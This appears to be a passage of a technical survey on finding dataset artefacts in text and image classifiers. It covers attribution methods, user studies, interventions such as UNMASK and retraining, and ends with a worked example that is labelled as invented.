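Attributions can help an analyst choose what to test only if the analyst notices the cue in them. This is much easier for an analyst who already suspects a particular cue. Someone who suspects agency tags, for example, can check whether the tag scores highly in a few articles that carry one. Without a particular suspicion, the analyst has to pick articles without knowing which ones contain an artefact, read the highlights and realise that something in them doesn't belong. Most tests with planted shortcuts measured something closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering an artefact, because the researchers knew which token to look for and scored only texts that contained it.

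The experiments that most clearly separate the two tasks used pictures, and their participants did not see SHAP explanations. Some of the findings should still apply to text.

### Birds in the sky, dogs in the bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown empty backgrounds, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned the backgrounds. They computed attribution maps with 15 methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, and concluded that the maps highlight the background.

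They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, a model's predictions and maps from three gradient methods, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings under the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

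They were firmer about a model trained on wrong labels (1, 2 and 1), mainly because they could see its wrong predictions. Wrong predictions would rarely help someone find a dataset artefact, because a classifier that has learned one makes few mistakes on texts from its own corpus.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Two years later, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, which show a child's stage of development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three shortcuts in the training images of one class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

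To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever shortcut and class they tested.

They then made attribution maps with four gradient methods and measured how similar pairs of maps looked. On their scale, two random images score close to 0, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the four methods and three sets of images:

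| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model on images with the shortcut; ideal map that marks only the shortcut | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models on images without the shortcut | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models on images with the shortcut | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
| False alarm, ideal map | Normal model on images with the shortcut; ideal map | 0.41–0.81 | – |

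A high value is good in the first row and bad in the others. If an engineer knows about the tag and generates maps for images that contain it, the maps usually highlight it. The results for stripes are similar. The maps hardly ever highlight the blur, even on images that contain it.

False alarms are just as serious. Maps from normal models also highlighted the tag, although these models did not use it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal model's maps were slightly more similar to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious model's were (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a normal model relied on it.

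The cause-for-concern measure simulates the situation of an engineer who sees only images without the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. The evidence is less clear, because three of the four methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag, so the two models' maps did differ. But an engineer with one model has no normal model to compare it with, and a map of a hand without a tag cannot highlight a tag. Comparing two normal models would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation between training runs.

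The team also tested two other kinds of explanation, concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but was less reliable for the blur. When the team tested only concepts for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For an image with a tag, the list contained more images with tags, but the user still had to choose an image with a tag and notice what the listed images had in common.

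### Two hundred people and a faulty model

In the same study, 200 people rated dog-breed models for deployment on the same five-point scale. About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and about half had little or no familiarity with the field. The team warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other (blinded) group nothing. Participants saw a map from SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), concept scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions. The median ratings were:

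| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who were not warned did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any method. Among those who were warned, only people who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

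The explanations had some effect on the blinded group. Without them, people gave both models a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad or concept scores, they gave the spurious model a 3, which suggests some doubt but not enough to keep a faulty model out of use. The warning seems to have made people who saw concept scores more suspicious in general, because their rating of the normal model also fell by a point. The gap between the two models was one point with or without the warning, though medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a real improvement.

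### What carries over to text

The exact values don't carry over, because the study used gradient maps of pixels. But some of the difficulties don't depend on the medium.

An explanation of a text can't highlight an artefact that the text doesn't contain. If a website's boilerplate line occurs in 1% of articles, a random sample of 50 articles has a 60% chance of not including the line at all. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, and explaining the output for the class that the signal indicates, but this is possible only for people who already suspect a particular signal.

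Style in text is more like the blur than the tag, and may be even harder for an explanation to show. The blur had a location, so the researchers could draw an ideal map for it, but it isn't clear which words an ideal explanation would highlight when the artefact is uniform sentence length.

Tables of style measures avoid this problem in much the same way as concept activation does, because somebody has chosen each column as a concept to test. When Pudasaini's team found the paragraph artefact, they were in effect confirming one of 38 candidate artefacts.

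Text has the advantage that people can read a highlighted word and count how often it occurs under each label, so they can discover an artefact if it is conspicuous enough. The crowd workers in Ribeiro's study did so with the newsgroup classifier.

Artefacts are harder to find when the visible cue stands in for something else. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, 2023) found that explanations helped people notice a model's direct bias against a protected group, but not bias that worked through a related feature. Telling people about the bias or the correlation helped with the indirect kind. Similarly, a reader who sees "said" and "Tuesday" highlighted in a news article has to work out that these words are a sign of newswire copy.

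Clearer charts may not be enough either. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, a 2025 study of explanation charts, reports that showing the size and direction of each feature's effect improved people's understanding by 0.68 standard deviations, but their perception of bias by only 0.22.

### Tracing a prediction back to the training texts

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, introduced training-feature attribution to try to make artefacts in text easier to discover. The method first finds the training texts that most influenced a prediction, or those that BERT represents most similarly to the classified text. It then scores the words in those training texts by how much they contribute to the influence or similarity. If a model classifies the tweet "yo man what's up" as toxic, the method might retrieve a toxic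 training tweet and highlight "yo" in it, which would suggest that the model has learned to associate a dialect with toxicity.

The highlighted words come from the training texts, so they can include words that are absent from the text being explained. This could help with the missing agency tag, which SHAP can't score. An analyst can also combine the results for many training texts, for example by counting how often each word ranks first.

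Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tried to recover artefacts that they already knew about:

| Test | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Training-feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted word ranks first | 12.1% | 13.5% | 30.1–99.0% |
| Film rating among the top five words | 64% | 78% | 48–99% |
| Top word occurs in both sentences of an inference pair | – | – | 37.9–80.9% |

In the first test, the researchers added "dragon" to positive film reviews and "lizard" to negative ones, in 30% of the training data. The second test used real reviews containing a rating such as "8/10". In the third, the artefact was that BERT tends to assume a hypothesis follows from a premise when the two share words. Highlighting words in the test sentences would not reveal this, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Choosing a training word at random would succeed 16.7% of the time.

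The 12 to 13% for simple word attribution is misleadingly low. Bastings and colleagues trace it to a poor configuration, which averages each token's gradients instead of taking their norm. But in their test on film-review sentences, averaging still ranked a planted token first 41 to 43% of the time, so the configuration may not fully explain the low figure. It may also be low because "dragon" and "lizard" always agreed with the review's real sentiment, so the model could often have predicted the sentiment without them.

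The team then looked for artefacts that nobody had reported. In a corpus of offensive tweets, they read the most influential training texts in full and saw nothing wrong with them. Word scores were more useful. Among words not on a list of hate terms, training-feature attribution picked out "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is", and ordinary word attribution also found some punctuation. Masking any one of these tokens changed 5 to 33% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token. The exclamation mark is a plausible artefact, but "white" and "trash" together form an insult, so a good detector might use them.

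Their other discovery was a pattern in how questions were phrased. In a corpus of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the most influential training questions often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing this to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but the model reversed only 23%. The researchers point out that this form does not go with one particular answer, so it doesn't fit their definition of an artefact. It is still a serious fault, and they noticed it by reading whole questions side by side.

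### Nine graduate students

To find out whether other people could use the method, the team planted three kinds of artefact in film reviews: neutral adjectives, common first names and gendered pronouns. They recruited nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. Each student completed three tasks, each with a different method and kind of artefact. In each task, the student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could also type in their own texts to see the model's output.

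| Explanation | Artefacts identified | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only whole training reviews mostly gave up early. The combined method did best, but with nine people the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is tentative. Integrated gradients might also have done better with the norm.

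Even 47% is probably optimistic for finding artefacts in practice, because the students knew that there was an artefact and that it consisted of particular words. They also saw only the classifier's mistakes, from a test set in which the team had deliberately broken the link between the planted words and the label. An ordinary random split would have kept that link and left few such mistakes to examine. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach. For a news classifier, building one might mean collecting articles from publishers absent from the training data before looking at any explanations.

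### Explanations that please or persuade

A person who can't predict what a classifier will do probably hasn't understood which cues it uses. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, a 2024 user study, asked people to predict a detector's decisions before and after seeing explanations. SHAP improved their predictions the most, but the improvement was not statistically significant. LIME made their predictions 13.12% worse, although they rated it the most useful of the three methods tested.

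In Arora, Pruthi and colleagues' *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), crowd workers edited hotel reviews to make a detector of fake reviews less confident in its original decision. Workers who saw explanations of single BERT predictions did no better at this than workers who saw no explanations. Workers did improve when they saw word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. This suggests that people looking for artefacts should start with a list of words that matter across the corpus, then read individual explanations to see how those words occur.

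Explanations can also make people trust a classifier more without helping them check it. Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, showed 180 people 12 political headlines, half of them true, with an automated fact-checker's verdict on each. Five groups of 30 each saw a different kind of explanation as well, and a sixth saw only the verdict. Agreement with the verdict averaged 3.49 out of 4 among people who saw SHAP charts and 3.24 among those who saw no explanation. No other kind of explanation raised agreement significantly. LIME and SHAP made people's judgements more uniform, but no explanation affected whether they intended to share the stories.

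These explanations were mock-ups. Lim and Perrault gave the words the same scores in the LIME, SHAP and attention displays, but agreement was only 3.21 for attention. They suggest that SHAP was more convincing because its colours showed which way each word pushed the verdict. The experiment measured how persuasive the explanations were. It did not test whether people could find artefacts, because the verdicts were apparently always correct and participants had no faulty fact-checker to catch.

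In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake reviews, most participants disliked word highlighting and strongly preferred explanations in prose. Prose could describe what a group of highlighted words has in common, but the LIME result is a reason not to treat this preference as evidence that prose is more useful.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that lists patterns in a classifier's internal activity, with example texts and error rates for each. After a tutorial, participants had 30 minutes to explore a news classifier freely. Researchers can use such a session to see how people search, but to measure how often people find artefacts, they would need to plant one without telling participants.

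Another option is to have a language model suggest cues, so that a person doesn't have to suspect one first. Ravuru and Srivastava had the model write each cue as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. An analyst can run these programs on the whole corpus and then test the classifier only on the cues that correlate with a label.

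## Confirming a suspected artefact by changing the text or the data

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier uses a suspected cue is to change the cue and see how the output changes. Attributions are often computed from altered texts too, but the explanation method determines the alterations, many of them drastic, and averages the results into one score. An intervention compares two complete texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue. In the example news article, which has an agency tag and a measured verb, deleting the tag lowers the model's probability of "reliable news" from 0.92 to 0.60, a difference of 0.32. The tag's SHAP value is higher, at 0.36, because it also includes the tag's effect when the verb is missing.

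An intervention settles whether the model uses the cue. Whether it should use it is still a judgement about the task.

### What each kind of intervention can show

| Intervention | What a clear effect shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the cue out of texts that contain it | This model's output depends on the cue in these texts | A cue with a backup elsewhere in the text |
| Insert the cue into texts of the other class | The cue can outweigh genuine evidence | A cue that works only together with others |
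| Neutralise the cue in the training data and retrain | Models trained on the original data owe some of their behaviour to the cue | What the original model does with a particular text |
| Test on a corpus that lacks the cue | The classifier depends on something that the new corpus lacks | Which of the differences between the corpora matters |

Deleting and inserting a suspected cue work best together. Deleting a publisher's tag does not change the prediction if a footer gives the model the same information, but inserting the tag into an article that has neither the tag nor the footer would reveal that the model depends on it. Insertion also helps with texts that lack the cue, where SHAP cannot score it.

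Eshuijs and colleagues used insertion to measure how much planted actors' names reduced accuracy, and found a drop even when the names predicted the label imperfectly. When each name occurred in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and 20% of those reviews had the "wrong" label for that name, inserting the names into test reviews of the opposite class still cut accuracy by 4 percentage points.

Retraining produces a different model, which may learn a substitute for the removed cue, as Ribeiro's newsgroup classifier did. A test on another corpus is the closest to real use but gives the least evidence about causes. When accuracy falls on unfamiliar news sites, for example, the absence of the publishers seen in training is a likely reason, but topics and dates may have changed as well. A good score can mislead if the new corpus shares the artefact, as in the phishing tests that again took their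 legitimate emails from Enron.

### When an edit changes more than the cue

A short program can delete a tag without changing anything else, but making a text more formal or more cheerful requires rewriting it. Researchers now usually use a language model for this, but language models also make unrequested corrections. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes even when they told it to change only one specified property.

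One proposed method is to rewrite the text twice, first to change the property and then to change it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. That way, both texts in the comparison have had the same tidying from rewriting.

To test this, they scrambled the spelling of some words only in film reviews that began with a vowel. They then scored the reviews with a reward model, a network that rates the quality of a chatbot's answers. The first letter should make almost no difference to the score. One misspelt review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again when that version was rewritten to begin with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of zero.

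The single-rewrite estimate also moved further from zero on average as the team added more misspellings, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In a second test, the team measured how text length affected a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Both kinds of rewriting gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the team made long reviews in the test data more likely to be positive.

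The method works only if the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the property. The first assumption could easily fail, since a model asked to make a text formal may correct more spelling than one asked to make it casual. Still, rewriting 25,000 reviews in both directions costs about $60, so the method is a cheap improvement on a single rewrite.

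Edits used to test a detector of AI-written text need to be mechanical, such as joining paragraphs or replacing punctuation marks. If GPT-4o rewrites a human essay, the correct label changes because the essay is no longer human-written.

### UNMASK, from proposed patterns to tested cues

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to automate the process, from proposing patterns to retraining the model. They began with 5,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the inference corpus. They gave GPT-4o the pairs in batches of 40, without labels, and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, GPT-4o wrote a description and a one-line program that returns true or false for any pair. One program checks whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.

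A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each program matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Of the 625 patterns, 172 remained after duplicates and programs that were still faulty were removed.

The next stage was statistical. Let a be the number of pairs that have both the pattern and a given label, and b the number that have the pattern and another label. Let c and d be the same counts for pairs without the pattern. Then

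odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d)

Ravuru and Srivastava first tested each pattern on 70% of the pairs. A pattern passed if its odds ratio was at least 1.5 and its association with the label was statistically significant after correction for the number of patterns tested. It then had to pass again on the other 30%. They grouped patterns that tended to occur together, took the best from each group, and kept the ten with the highest scores for strength, frequency and precision.

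They then looked for signs that the models used these patterns. They took pairs that had a pattern but not its usual label, and checked whether the model still predicted that label more often than for pairs without the pattern. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten patterns. This check doesn't require editing the text, but it shows only a correlation, since pairs with a pattern may have something else in common.

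For the decisive test, GPT-4o edited each pair as little as possible until the program returned "false". Qwen then labelled the edited pair without knowing the intended answer, and the edit counted only if the label had stayed the same. For each accepted edit, the researchers calculated

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

where "label" is the one that goes with the pattern. They counted a pattern as used if the average Δp was below −0.03 and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. Six of the ten results were:

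| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δp, in percentage points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
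| Words like "all" in one sentence and "none" in the other | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model. The patterns with the largest odds ratios did not have the largest effects. Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise the last row, where the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed for both models.

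But "not confirmed" would be a fairer verdict in that row than "not used", because the result doesn't show that the models ignore the pattern. The average change of 7.4 points is almost as large as the one for negation words. The pattern failed the test because it is rare and hard to edit out, which left only 27 usable pairs, compared with 421 for negation. The researchers calculate that a test this small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw, even with a looser threshold than the one they used. They would need about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance at their own threshold.

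The edits also have weaknesses. A human reviewer checked 100 of them, half from MultiNLI and half from a corpus of online comments, and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. However, a pattern counts as removed if the program no longer finds it. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o rewrote a sentence containing "neither", "nor" and "no one" using "cannot" and "unknown". The program's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the edit passed even though the sentence still contains a negation. Edits like this would make BERT's reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

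Other features of the method tend to inflate Δp instead. When a pair had several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the Δp for each pattern includes some of the effect of the others. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δp is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone, and that no edit can hold everything else in the text fixed.

### Sentiment words and the limits of programs

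The researchers also ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, where they expected it to find nothing. The strongest patterns were lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns in one set and eight in the other appeared in enough reviews to test. None counted as used by BERT, and the average change in probability was under 1 point.

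They suggest that the model has learned to ignore these words as surface cues. A simpler explanation is that the edits had to keep the review favourable. If an edit removes "superb" but the rest of the review still praises the film, a model that relies heavily on sentiment words has plenty of others to use. The result is reassuring because it shows that BERT doesn't need these particular words, but BERT may still use them.

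UNMASK only finds patterns that can be written as a line of code. Such code can count words, bullet points or line breaks. In one category of a set of ranked chatbot answers, UNMASK found that answers over 300 words were more often the rejected ones. It could therefore have proposed the paragraph count as a cue in detectors of AI-written text. Ravuru and Srivastava say it cannot find biases of topic or style, because no simple true-or-false rule captures them. It would probably miss a news agency's house style, except for a few telltale words.

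### Changing the training data

The same programs can help repair a model. CivilComments is a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as Muslim or black. A classifier that treats identity words as signs of toxicity can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on some groups of comments. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, here the lowest accuracy among 16 groups (toxic and non-toxic comments for each identity).

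BERT's average accuracy was 93%, but its worst-group accuracy was 59%. UNMASK found ten patterns without using the identity labels, and six of them included identity words. For each pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava divided the training comments into four groups by whether they had the pattern and whether they were toxic, then took equal numbers from each group so that the pattern no longer predicted the label. They retrained only BERT's last layer, using the samples for the nine patterns that also passed a test in which GPT-4o removed them one at a time. Worst-group accuracy rose to 72%, and average accuracy fell to 91%. An earlier study that used the identity labels to form the groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70%.

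The benefit depended on the retraining method. With the first method, UNMASK's patterns did better than single words strongly linked to toxicity and filtered by the same statistics, which gave 68%. With another, a simple list of such words did better than UNMASK (69% against 66%). On MultiNLI, retraining BERT's last layer did not help, but training the whole model alongside a small helper model given only the patterns did, because it left the main model less to gain from learning them. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65% on HANS, a test where the sentences in each pair share many words but half the pairs are not entailments.

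One of the ten patterns in CivilComments was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. That is strong evidence that BERT relies on insults, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. The reviewer judged that nearly all the edited comments were still toxic, so the fault here is that BERT often misses hostility that doesn't come with a familiar insult.

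Balancing the data is often better than deleting words from it, because a cue can take many forms. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied reviews in which most mentions of food were positive. A model trained on them might treat "Thai steak" as a sign of a positive review even if it had never seen the phrase, because it represents words for food similarly. Deleting "burger" and "salsa" from the training data wouldn't prevent this. The team had ChatGPT write extra reviews that mention the concept but have the rarer label. They report that this reduced the bias more than deleting words did.

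Their measure of bias works without editing any test texts. For reviews with two labels, it is

bias = (accuracy on positive reviews with the concept − accuracy on those without) − (the same difference for negative reviews)

A positive value means that mentioning the concept pushes predictions towards "positive". The team also made an imbalance worse to see whether the model's bias would grow. Removing every negative film review that mentioned acting raised DistilBERT's bias from 3.7 to 8.7 points, but doing the same for music lowered it from 12.1 to 8.3. The measure compares different reviews, so some of the measured bias may reflect how hard those reviews are to classify.

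### Changing the inside of the model

When a cue is hard to edit out of a text, researchers can sometimes change the network instead. Eshuijs and colleagues identified the attention heads in GPT-2 that responded to the planted actors and directly shifted the prediction towards a label. The planted names reduced accuracy by 30 points on average, but only by 6 once these heads were switched off. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than 1 point. Two names are a simple cue, however, and the team warn that other heads can compensate for those that are switched off.

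At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, each of which usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder divides this representation more finely. It is a second network that learns to convert the list into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token, and to rebuild the original list from those features. Many of the features respond to something a person can recognise. If one responded to newswire style, for instance, a researcher could set it to zero and see how the classifier's output changed, without rewriting any articles.

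SHAP is an obvious way to choose which features to change when there are tens of thousands of them. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested how well SHAP values predict the effects of changing a feature. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the 32,768 features of an autoencoder at the eighth layer of GPT-2. They then computed SHAP values for the features in each classifier.

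Then they intervened on GPT-2 itself. In ablation, they set a feature to zero. In steering, they added a fixed amount to it, scaled to the feature's usual size. After each change, they measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word had moved. Their main test covered 116 features that were active reasonably often. The table gives rank correlations with the effects of steering, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none:

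| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, logistic regression | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Only four of these correlations are clearly different from zero: 0.26, 0.41 and the two values of 0.28. In this test, SHAP was therefore slightly useful for finding features with large effects, but not for predicting the direction of those effects. The ablation results for SHAP were −0.05 and 0.19 for size, but they came from only 20 randomly chosen features, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

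The failure to predict direction is less serious than it looks, because Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear model, that average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in the background. Both sets of sentences came from the same corpus, so the difference and the sign of the score are mostly due to chance. That would explain why the plain weights predicted direction much better.

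SHAP values for single sentences avoid this problem, and they predicted the direction of an effect clearly better, though still weakly. In an ablation test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared both kinds of score with the effects of removing features that were active in each sentence. The single-sentence values had average correlations with direction of 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. They were not clearly better at predicting the size of an effect. With only 116 features to test, anyone with access to the network can measure the effects directly instead of relying on SHAP.

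### Attributions that recur across training runs

Before editing texts to test a highlighted word, it is worth checking that the word is still highlighted when the model is retrained. *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter for this, the Stable Attribution Class Explanation method, and applies it to 38,760 English web texts in eight categories, including news and other narratives, opinion, how-to guides and song lyrics.

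They trained a multilingual language model, XLM-R, on about two thirds of the texts and used integrated gradients to explain its correct predictions on the rest. For each text, they kept the 20 words with the highest scores. They did this 100 times, each time with a new random split of the texts and a new last layer, and averaged each word's scores within each category. They then discarded every word they had kept in fewer than 70% of the runs.

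Without this last step, the lists were mostly noise. The top ten words for informational texts included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald", and none of the ten appeared in more than three runs. The highest-ranked stable word, "abstract", appeared in 98 runs but ranked only 45th. To collect 100 stable words for a category, the team had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

Part of this instability comes from how rare some words are, not from the model. A word that occurs in only one text can't be selected in the two thirds of runs where that text is used for training. The filter also favours common words, since a word only has to reach the top 20 in one text per run. A rare artefact could therefore fail the filter even if every model relied on it.

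A stable word can still be an artefact. The stable words for lyrics include "lyricsmode", apparently the name of a lyrics website, which appeared in 91 runs. "Wordpress" and "flickr" were stable signs of a narrative, and "monday" to "thursday" were stable signs of an opinion piece. Artefacts are part of the corpus, so models trained on different samples of it will tend to learn the same ones. The filter removes words that models picked up by chance in training and leaves a shorter list to investigate, which may well include artefacts.

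### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, shows how these methods might fit together. A team has trained a detector of machine-written essays on 38 measures of style, and it correctly classifies about 95% of 2,000 held-out essays, half of them written by humans. Paragraph count comes sixth in a chart of global SHAP importance, with an average of 0.29 on the log-odds scale, so it would attract little attention.

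The team first explains the detector's errors and its correct decisions separately. In 8 of the 60 human essays that the detector wrongly flagged, paragraph count has the highest score, and each of these essays is a single block of text. Of the 960 machine essays that it caught, 152 are also single blocks in which paragraph count has the highest score. If the team had looked only at the errors, it would have considered the single-block cue a minor problem and missed how much the detector's accuracy depends on it.

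Next, the team averages the scores only over the essays that contain the cue. In the 160 single-block essays, paragraph count contributes +2.5 on average, more than any other measure. In the other 92% of essays, it contributes about 0.1 in either direction, which is why the overall average is so low (0.08 × 2.5 + 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.29). Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) made a similar adjustment in *Class Explanations* when they explained a classifier of Swedish parliamentary speeches. They divided each word's total LIME score by the number of times the word occurred. This moved words like "som" ("as") to the bottom of the list for the Moderate party and "vänsterregering" ("left-wing government") to the top.

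The team then varies the background and the method. Paragraph count's score for a single-block essay is +2.5 against 100 essays from the training corpus and +2.6 against human essays only. Against a background of only single-block essays, the score is exactly zero because the paragraph count is always one. KernelSHAP with enough samples agrees with TreeSHAP, and LIME also ranks paragraph count first. This agreement makes a calculation error unlikely, though it doesn't replace an intervention. Paragraph count also ranks first for single-block essays in 23 of 25 detectors trained with different random seeds, so the result isn't specific to one training run.

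The team now uses a short program to join the paragraphs of 200 human essays that the detector had passed into one block each, and recalculates all 38 measures. The detector flags 150 of them. As a control, the program moves the paragraph breaks in the same essays without changing their number, and the detector flags 6. The team also splits the 152 machine-written blocks into five paragraphs each, and the detector now misses 30. The other 122 evidently contain enough other evidence for the detector to flag them. The correct labels stay the same throughout, because these edits don't change who wrote the essays.

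The cue arose because the script that saved one language model's essays for the corpus removed their line breaks. It is an artefact, since machine-written essays need not be a single paragraph.

To neutralise the cue, the team joins the paragraphs in every training essay and every essay the detector will judge, then retrains. Dropping the paragraph-count column would be simpler, but line breaks might still affect other measures, such as the compression ratio. The team then runs the same explanations on the new detector and finds that the share of straight quotation marks has risen from 14th place to second. The script may also have converted curly quotation marks to straight ones, so the team needs to test this feature with separate edits before calling it an artefact.

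Finally, the team tests both detectors on 2,000 essays from a school, half of them human, where the submission form removes all line breaks:

| Measure | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test essays | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Human essays wrongly flagged at the school | 78% | 15% |
| Machine essays caught at the school | 99% | 88% |
| Accuracy at the school | 60.5% | 86.5% |

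The artefact raised accuracy on the original test by 1.2 points, so a developer who looked only at that score would have kept the worse detector. Both detectors classified the same school essays, so differences between the two corpora cannot explain the gap between the detectors. Those differences may explain why the retrained detector still does worse on the school essays than on the original ones, and the quotation marks are the obvious difference to test next.
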